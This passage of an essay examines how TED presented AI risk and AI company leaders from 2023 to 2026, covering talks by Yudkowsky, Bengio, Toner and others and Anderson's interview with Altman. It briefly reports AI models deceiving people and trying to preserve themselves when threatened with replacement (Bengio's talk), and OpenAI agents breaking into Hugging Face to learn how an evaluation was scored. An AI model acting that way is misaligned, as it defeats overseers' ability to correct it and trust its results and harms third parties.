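Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on alignment, spoke between Marcus and Wang. TED invited him only on the Friday before the Tuesday session. He had six minutes and no slides, and he read the talk from his phone (VC Cafe, 2023). MediaPost reported that Anderson told the audience the late invitation was meant to add an even more urgent voice. TED seldom explains an invitation, and this explanation implies that Anderson thought the session wasn't alarming enough without Yudkowsky.

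Yudkowsky began by saying that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. Engineers adjust enormous tables of numbers until the results improve. He expected companies to produce something smarter than humanity this way. His wild guess was that it would take no more than two further breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He said that rewarding a system for answers people like wouldn't give it good aims that lasted once it was smarter than the people judging it.

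His central argument was that humanity gets one try. Scientists usually learn from their mistakes, but an AI clever enough to be dangerous would differ in important ways from the weaker ones people had practised on, so a safety method might fail for the first time on a system that could kill everyone. "We do not get to learn from our mistakes and try again," he said. He added that there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, and no real engineering plan for him to criticise.

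Yudkowsky couldn't describe how people would lose, any more than he could predict the moves of a top chess program, but he could predict who would win. This partly answers the complaint that his story has no plot, but it doesn't explain why the machine would be an opponent. Anderson asked him about that, since AIs don't feel envy or anger. Yudkowsky replied that almost any goal without a stopping point requires ever more material and energy, and gives a machine a reason to prevent people from building a rival. He most needed to show that training produces goals like that, but he had no time to do it.

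Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track sales of the specialised chips, monitor every data centre, and be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one in a country outside the agreement. He didn't expect any of this to happen. Anderson said some people in AI feared such views could make Yudkowsky a destructive figure, and asked him where he drew the line. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed violence by individuals, that it wouldn't work, and that all international agreements ultimately rest on force. One commenter objected that countless trade and climate agreements rest on mutual benefit instead.

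Yudkowsky and Brockman disagree mainly about whether mistakes with weak systems teach people enough to handle strong ones. Brockman assumes they do when he argues for early release. Yudkowsky thinks those lessons will stop working when mistakes are most dangerous. They spoke in separate slots on the same morning, and the audience never heard either respond to the other.

Parts of the audience laughed nervously, and many people stood to applaud. People who already shared Yudkowsky's fears were divided about the talk. One person who credited him with drawing them into the field thought the delivery was terrible and worried he was turning people against the cause. Others thought his lack of polish helped because it made him look like a scientist warning of a disaster rather than someone seeking status. Some wished he had talked about hacked power stations or engineered viruses instead of speculative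 technologies that sound like science fiction. A local TEDx channel posted the recording before TED did, and some viewers took it for a talk from a volunteer event.

### The first TED AI conference and Luccioni's talk

That October TED held its first conference devoted to AI, a one-day event in San Francisco with more than 30 talks. Dücker (2024) reports in *Insights from TED's first AI conference* that AI safety came up in many of them and that the speakers reached no consensus. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the online teaching company Coursera, opened the day by saying that the world needs more AI, not less. He compared AI to electricity, treated its faults as engineering problems and rejected calls for a pause.

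Tegmark, who had helped organise an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause, returned with a darker message than in 2018. He said that things had gone worse than he had expected, and that machines would outsmart people within two or three years. Those three years ended in October 2026, with AI ahead of most people at a good deal of intellectual work but not in control of society. His best point, which didn't depend on the date, was that almost none of the benefits that excite people require superintelligence, so companies could concentrate on tools whose behaviour they can formally prove safe.

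Eric Topol, a cardiologist who also spoke there, was glad to hear both sides but thought it would have been more useful to see them discuss the subject with each other. Tegmark had already joined such a discussion four months earlier, in a public debate in Canada on whether AI poses an existential threat. The other participants were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Griffiths (2023) interviewed beforehand.

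At the conference, concern about AI came from people building it as well as from outsiders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, stood by his 2009 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said he would slow things down if he had a magic wand. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, promised cheap and tireless AI doctors while leading a project to control systems much smarter than people. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, talked about the unhealthy competition between AI companies, which Brockman hadn't addressed in April.

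Topol also found TED's fact-checkers stricter than any he had dealt with, including The New Yorker's. They asked for copies of nearly all of his more than 25 references and disallowed the one that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Such checks can catch a misquoted study, but they can't do much to test the forecasts that talks about existential risk mostly depend on.

In *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, a talk TED posted in November 2023, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni objected to the emphasis on existential risk. A stranger had emailed her to say that her work would end humanity. She said that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, but that AI already damages the climate, uses artists' work without their consent and discriminates against entire communities. Training Bloom, an open language model she had worked on, used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year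 and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training GPT-3 emitted about 20 times as much. Luccioni also presented practical tools such as CodeCarbon, which estimates the emissions from training a model. Her evidence for present harm is much firmer than anyone's evidence about superintelligence. But people insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down, and uncertainty about the next 20 years is likewise a poor reason to ignore the risks.

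### Does TED amplify doom?

Critics of line-ups like these complain that presenting a speculative fear on a famous stage makes it look like settled expert opinion, and that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Luccioni made the second complaint on TED's platform, though about the public debate, not TED's choice of speakers.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of AI hype, makes a more suspicious version of the charge. She argues that AI companies talk about destroying humanity to make their products sound powerful and to distract from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She was criticising the companies in general, not TED. Her explanation fits Brockman better than Yudkowsky, since Brockman told the audience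 that OpenAI felt both excitement and concern, while Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the companies' largest projects.

Leberecht does name TED. He called Yudkowsky a doomsayer who seemed to be grieving already, but he criticized the people building AI more harshly and found none of them particularly trustworthy. He thought their concern sounded casual and attributed this to their commercial interests. Attendees who left the conference more worried, as he did, may have been alarmed by the optimists.

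TED's defenders can reply that the risk is real and that people need to hear about it even if it frightens them. Legg and Sutskever took it seriously enough to work mainly on safety. Bender would discount that as marketing, but Yudkowsky and Tegmark are harder to discount that way. TED's defenders can also say that optimists got plenty of time. Only one of the six talks in the April session was mainly about extinction, and it was a six-minute late addition. Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023) reports that two days later TED gave a session to artists who work with AI, including K Allado-McDowell, who had written a book with GPT-3. A start-up investor writing in VC Cafe thought TED had balanced promise and danger well but had offered no real answers to the dangers.

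The line-up therefore gives little support to the claim that TED amplified doom in 2023, although Anderson did make a special effort to include warnings of doom. The complaint about distraction is better supported, since the April session covered extinction and war with China, but nobody gave a full talk on jobs or discrimination.

### How the talks have held up

In *TED, AI, and the test of time*, Marcus (2024) reviewed the talks a year later. He credited TED, "a pretty optimistic place", with giving time to AI's darkest pessimist and to two speakers he considered realists, Choi and himself. He then assessed every speaker except Wang. The image generation Brockman had demonstrated still struggled with the alphabet. Khan's tutor had received a scathing review in The Wall Street Journal, partly because it made mistakes in basic maths. By his account, Choi had been right that language models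 were unreliable, and he had been right that criminals and propagandists would use them. On Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would kill everyone, Marcus was "happy to report that so far it hasn't". He concluded that the realists had judged best.

Marcus was assessing his own work, and a year was too short a test. Yudkowsky had given no date for his prediction, which is also hard to score because nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true.

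In late 2026, the optimists' claims about what AI can do look considerably stronger. Image generators can spell, the leading models can solve Choi's laundry puzzle, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Choi's doubt about relying on scale alone has held up better than her examples, since developers also had to train models to reason through problems at length. According to Stanford HAI, she still describes large language models as too expensive and limited to a few companies. The revolution in education that Khan predicted has mostly not happened yet. According to Wharton Human-AI Research's *How AI Can (Actually) Transform Education*, he now warns that learning can suffer when pupils use AI as a shortcut.

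The dispute between Brockman and Yudkowsky is still open, but there is now more evidence. OpenAI has a billion users, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and releasing its models step by step has not led to a catastrophe. Marcus wrote in 2024 that machines were no closer to having the means or the motivation to wipe out humanity. That claim has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though their main motive seems to have been to find out how an evaluation was scored. Brockman could point out that people noticed, investigated and got another try. Yudkowsky could answer that they got one because the agents weren't yet capable enough to make the mistake fatal.

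## Lab leaders on stage and the charge of soft treatment, 2024 and 2025

The heads of AI at Google and Microsoft spoke on TED's main stage in April 2024, and Sam Altman spoke there a year later. These appearances are the main test of the charge that TED treats the leaders of AI companies too gently.

### Executives and critics at TED2024

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave Chris Anderson an interview that was mostly about science. He talked about AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 of these shapes over more than 40 years. AlphaFold predicted 200 million in one year, and DeepMind made them all freely available.

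Anderson then turned to the "Moloch trap", which Liv Boeree had described at TED AI. In this trap, competition drives companies to do things none of their leaders would choose alone. He asked Hassabis whether it was "terrifying" that ChatGPT had pushed Google into rushing out products. He also asked what would stop a company with $100 billion at stake from letting an AI rewrite its own code to catch up with a rival. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Hassabis replied that the labs must collaborate more as they get closer to AGI. He wanted the first AGI systems to have safe designs, ideally with mathematical guarantees, and thought many other kinds of systems could follow from those.

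Hassabis said it helped that most of the scientists in these labs know each other well. That is a weak answer, because Anderson had asked about shareholders' money, which friendships between scientists don't control. Anderson asked about the role of governments but didn't press him on how the labs would cooperate. He had also called Gemini, Google's AI model, partly embarrassing, but told Hassabis he wouldn't ask about it because Hassabis had dealt with it elsewhere.

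Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was then running Microsoft AI, gave a talk and took questions afterward. He proposed thinking of AI as a new digital species (Suleyman, 2024). He argued that the word "tool" hides how much these systems can do without direct human control, and that people can't control what they don't understand. In *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, McKay wrote that the comparison was probably premature. Suleyman took it back before the talk ended, saying that AI is made from everything people have created and so "isn't a new species at all".

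Anderson pointed out that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, and asked whether a problem could develop within an hour. Suleyman said there was no evidence for that. He thought AI was very unlikely to start replicating itself by accident, and that engineers should avoid building in the ability. He was more worried about autonomy and about systems that improve their own code without oversight, though he thought such systems were five to ten years away. He also said it was hard to name any harm that a language model had caused so far. Anderson did not challenge this, although Sasha Luccioni had named several in a TED talk five months earlier.

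The critics had shorter slots and more practical proposals. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023, and she left after he returned. She wanted companies to disclose what they are building, what it can do and how they manage the risks. According to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*, she also wanted outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and a system for reporting incidents, like the one used after plane crashes. In *How to Govern AI*, Toner told the audience not to be intimidated by technologists who act as though only people who know the technical details may have an opinion.

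In *Your right to repair AI systems*, Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for flaws, began with the example of farmers who had fought for the right to repair their own AI-powered tractors. She argued that everyone should be able to report and patch faults in AI systems, or even retrain the systems for their own uses.

Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) concluded that the big names had made only brief nods to the risks and offered few new ideas for dealing with them. Those speakers included the investor Vinod Khosla, who promised free medical advice and education for all. The headline fairly describes the stage time, since Hassabis and Suleyman had about 48 minutes between them and Toner and Chowdhury had about 22. Anderson raised the risks with both executives but never asked either of them whether he would accept outside auditors, though he could have asked Suleyman,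 who spoke on the same day as Toner.

### Bengio, Tristan Harris and Schmidt in 2025

TED2025 had more prominent critics. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI, spoke about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own. According to InspiringApps' *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference* (2025), he said that AI's planning abilities were doubling every seven months, and he presented research in which models deceived people and tried to preserve themselves when threatened with replacement.

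In *The catastrophic risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) gave a warning and proposed a technical remedy. He wants to build a "scientist AI" that has no agency of its own and acts as a guardrail against untrustworthy agents. He also wants companies to slow down on giving AI agency and to invest massively in safety research. The guardrail's advantage over earlier remedies is that it doesn't require anyone to give a powerful agent the right values first. But it would protect people only from agents whose developers chose or were required to use it, so Bengio's proposal still depends on regulation.

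Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had warned TED about social media eight years earlier. In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, he distinguished the "possible" future of abundance from the "probable" one that companies' incentives would produce. He thought the probable future would bring chaos if everyone got powerful AI without limits, or give a few companies or governments a dangerous amount of power if they kept it to themselves.

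He called for a "narrow path" between these, on which power comes with matching responsibility. Among other measures, he proposed making companies liable for harm, protecting whistleblowers and restricting AI companions for children. He thinks the race continues largely because everyone in it believes it is inevitable, and he cited limits on nuclear testing and genetic engineering as proof that people can stop such races. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear testing, though, because a country can detect another's nuclear test from far away but can't easily see what a rival is training in a data centre.

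In a 25-minute interview with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that AI was "wildly underhyped", according to TED's description. His claim was about how much change AI will bring, and Bengio could agree with him on that. The interview also shows that Anderson wasn't always the interviewer at TED.

### Cadwalladr's return

Carole Cadwalladr opened the week with the harshest attack on the technology companies. Her 2019 talk had led to a libel suit, and this time she accused Silicon Valley's leaders of helping Donald Trump carry out a "coup". She called them "collaborators" and said they were wrong to think an alliance with an autocrat would protect them. She compared Google's data on people with the files of the East German secret police. She said to "forget the killer robots" because the first AI apocalypse, a collapse of reliable information,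 had already arrived.

She ended with a talk that ChatGPT had written in her style. She called it "creepily plausible" and said OpenAI had trained the system on her work and personal data without her consent. She addressed Altman by name, knowing he would be on the same stage that Friday.

TechCentral.ie's *Journalist sues OpenAI over misuse of work, personal data* (2025) reported that she had announced a lawsuit against Altman. That seems to be a mistake, because in the transcript she published, she says she will turn to him and "say that this does not belong to you", and she never mentions suing him. TechCentral.ie also put her talk on the Thursday, but she gave it on the Monday.

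In *Speaking truth to tech gods*, Cadwalladr writes that TED let her say what she wanted, whereas the Guardian and Observer wouldn't let her write about the experience. She felt "waves of hostility" from some of the audience and heard cheering from others. TED published her talk before any other from the conference. TED's treatment of her is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects technology companies. But the next day Palmer Luckey, a defence contractor, stood on the same stage beside an autonomous missile and got a standing ovation.

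She also says that some of the companies she attacked sponsor the conference, but doesn't name them. Her remark doesn't establish that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft were paying TED when their executives spoke. But it makes her invitation a stronger sign of TED's independence, since TED evidently let her insult some of its sponsors.

### Anderson's interview with Altman

Altman appeared four days after Cadwalladr, on the last day of the conference. Anderson began by showing what he had made with OpenAI's products, including a picture of Charlie Brown imagining that he was an AI. He said the picture looked at first glance like "IP theft", and the audience applauded. Altman told them, "You can clap about that all you want. Enjoy."

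Anderson put Cadwalladr's complaint to Altman and asked whether anyone named in a prompt should get a share of the revenue. Altman said OpenAI's image generator already refuses to copy a named living artist, though it will imitate a studio or a movement. He thought it would be good to explore paying artists who opt in. VentureBeat (2025) reported in a heading that OpenAI "plans to pay artists", which is more than Altman promised. Cadwalladr's main objection was that OpenAI had trained its models on her writing without asking. Altman didn't answer that, and paying people named in prompts wouldn't address it.

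Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team and why. Altman said he didn't know the exact number and pointed to the company's track record. Anderson replied that a track record is little comfort when the technology's power is growing exponentially. This was one of his best follow-ups, because it challenged the case for gradual release that Greg Brockman had made in 2023. In reply, Altman repeated Brockman's argument.

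Anderson brought up Bengio's warning about agents. Altman called agents the most "consequential safety challenge" OpenAI had faced, but argued that "a good product is a safe product", since nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account. That gives OpenAI a reason to protect its customers, but a weaker one to protect everybody else. Fifteen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in. Asked about red lines, Altman referred to OpenAI's "preparedness framework", the company's document on which dangers to measure before a release, and gave few details.

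Anderson was less persistent about regulation. He reminded Altman of his earlier proposal to the US Senate that a new agency should license AI development. Altman said he had since "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought this was quite the right proposal. He now favoured outside safety testing, perhaps under a framework put together by the companies themselves. Anderson didn't ask what Altman had learned. He remarked that it was ironic to want a safety "agency" when agency was the dangerous thing, and moved on.

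#### Moral authority and the ring of power

Anderson had used one of OpenAI's own models to find the hardest question he could ask Altman. The result was "who granted you or anyone the moral authority" to reshape the destiny of the species, and how would he be accountable if he was wrong. Altman said Anderson had been asking versions of this for half an hour, and asked Anderson what he thought. When Anderson rephrased it as a question about Altman's core values, Altman said that some of the praise and some of the criticism of him was probably true and defended OpenAI's record, but he never said who could hold him to account.

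Anderson next showed a picture of the ring of power from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever holds it. Elon Musk had said that the ring had corrupted Altman. Altman asked for an example. Anderson mentioned OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which could make Altman extremely rich, but immediately added that he didn't think money was Altman's motive.

One commentator who worries about existential risk thought Anderson had held back, and listed eight answers he could have given. They included Altman's defeat of the board that tried to fire him and Altman's retreat from supporting regulation. The criticism is convincing, because Toner, a member of that board, had spoken at TED a year earlier, and Altman had confirmed his retreat on regulation minutes before.

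#### The button and the race

Anderson gave Altman a more personal version of the box question he had put to Brockman in 2023, asking whether he would press a button that would probably give his baby son an unbelievable life but had a 10% chance of destroying him. Altman said he wouldn't, and that he didn't feel he was doing anything like that with his work. Even the commentator who thought Anderson had been too gentle admired the question. But Anderson didn't ask the obvious follow-up, which was what Altman thought the real odds were.

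Anderson, citing Tristan Harris, asked whether Altman and his peers thought the race was inevitable and whether they could agree to slow down. Altman said companies already delay things that aren't ready or safe, and that all the main AI projects care a lot about safety. He added that most of them communicate with each other, "with one exception". Anderson didn't ask which one he meant. Altman didn't say whether he believed the race was inevitable, but he had more or less answered that earlier by comparing AI to a discovery in fundamental physics and saying "this is going to happen".

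Anderson's last proposal was a small summit of ethicists, technologists and lab leaders to agree on safety limits. Altman was more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted than in "small elite summits". Asking users what they want can settle how freely an image generator should depict violence, which was Altman's example, but it can't establish whether a system is safe to release. Anderson raised a similar objection, that large numbers of people often can't see where the next step leads. Altman hoped AI would help them to be wiser.

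#### Tough questions and gentle follow-ups

TED called the interview "probing". VentureBeat found it "sometimes tense" and noted that concrete answers on safeguards were hard to get. The transcript on The Singju Post supports both descriptions. Altman told Anderson, "I can tell from the conversation you're not a big AI fan," and Anderson protested that he used it every day.

But Anderson was also a considerate host. When he let slip something about OpenAI's growth that Altman had told him privately, he apologised and offered to edit it out. At the end he told Altman that everyone there would be "cheering you on to do the right thing", almost the same send-off he had given Hassabis. On this evidence the charge of soft treatment is half right. Anderson's opening questions were as hard as most critics could want, and he raised objections from Cadwalladr, Bengio and Tristan Harris when they weren't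 there to raise them, but he was softer once Altman had avoided a question.

Product demonstrations are better evidence for the charge. At the same conference, Google's Shahram Izadi introduced Android XR, software for headsets and smart glasses, and demonstrated glasses that could translate text and remember where the wearer had left things. His talk was much closer to an advertisement than the Altman interview was, and so was Brockman's 2023 demonstration.

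### Running times and formats

The table covers leaders of AI labs and prominent critics of the companies or their methods. Most of the running times come from TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist. Hassabis's comes from TwinMind's *How AI Is Unlocking the Secrets of Nature and the Universe*, and those for Suleyman, Toner, Chowdhury and Bengio come from video and podcast listings.

| Speaker | Conference | Format | Running time |
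|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab leaders** | | | |
| Brockman, OpenAI | TED2023 | Talk with questions | 30:09 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | TED2024 | Interview | 25:34 |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | TED2024 | Talk with questions | 22:01 |
| Altman, OpenAI | TED2025 | Interview | 47:29 |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Choi | TED2023 | Talk with questions | 16:02 |
| Marcus | TED2023 | Talk with questions | 14:02 |
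| Yudkowsky | TED2023 | Talk with questions | 10:32 |
| Toner | TED2024 | Solo talk | 11:16 |
| Chowdhury | TED2024 | Solo talk | 10:54 |
| Bengio | TED2025 | Solo talk | about 14:00 |
| Tristan Harris | TED2025 | Solo talk | 15:14 |
| Cadwalladr | TED2025 | Solo talk | 17:41 |

The four lab leaders had about 125 minutes in total, an average of 31 each, and the eight critics had about 110, an average of 14. Every leader ran past TED's 18-minute limit for talks, and no critic did.

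These minutes measure how much attention speakers got, not whether TED endorsed them. Altman spent much of his 47 minutes responding to other people's accusations, and Anderson was speaking for some of that time. Cadwalladr had nearly 18 minutes when nobody could interrupt her, which many speakers would prefer to a long interview. The same total also includes both Brockman's cheerful demonstration and Anderson's question about the 1% box.

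Still, the gap matters because a long interview lets a speaker explain a position, answer objections and come across as a person. TED gave that chance to Hassabis and Altman but to none of the eight critics. A long interview with Toner about what she saw on OpenAI's board would have been just as newsworthy as the one with Altman, though TED could reasonably say that there was more to ask Altman because his decisions affected hundreds of millions of people.

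Companies can also reuse a talk once TED has posted it. Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* presents Suleyman's talk on the company's website, with an invitation to browse its job openings. The consultancy PwC and TED made a film about AI that uses lines from the same talk.

### Khan, Davda and TED2026

Anderson's successors will decide whether this pattern continues. TED spent nine months looking for them and received several offers to buy it, according to TED (2025), but chose to remain a non-profit. Logan McClure Davda, who had worked there since 2008, now runs it day to day. Sal Khan guides its long-term strategy, including how it uses AI. According to Sherwood News' *We're way past peak TED Talk*, he still runs Khan Academy full time and TED doesn't pay him. Anderson stayed on the board to help with fundraising and curation.

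Khan has a closer working relationship with an AI lab than Anderson had. Khan Academy developed its tutor, Khanmigo, in partnership with OpenAI, and Microsoft has backed it too. Mishra (2026), in *Why Sal Khan't*, quotes Khan as saying that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, who "just didn't use it much". His candour about the results is reassuring, but he will still have a conflict of interest when TED next decides whether to invite OpenAI's leaders and who should question them.

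TED has also moved closer to the companies. In April 2026, TED, Khan Academy and the testing organisation ETS announced the Khan TED Institute, a low-cost higher education programme. ETS (2026) lists Google and Microsoft among the "corporate thought partners" that will help shape it.

Guest curators chose some of the talks at TED2026. Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, co-curated the conference and invited the team behind Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. The second day covered many aspects of AI, according to TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026). Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, warned that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs to AI. Her talk partly filled the gap that Axios had noticed in 2023. The philosopher Carissa Véliz attacked algorithms that predict how people will behave. The author Jonathan Haidt wanted companies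 to prove that AI is safe before anyone gives it to children.

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix argued that people should merge with AI because otherwise it will replace them, an idea similar to one in Anderson's 2015 essay. Khan interviewed Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, and another interview featured Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic. The next day Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, described watching it do something he hadn't programmed it to do. TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) paired him with Anil Seth, who studies consciousness and warned against mistaking such behaviour for an inner life.
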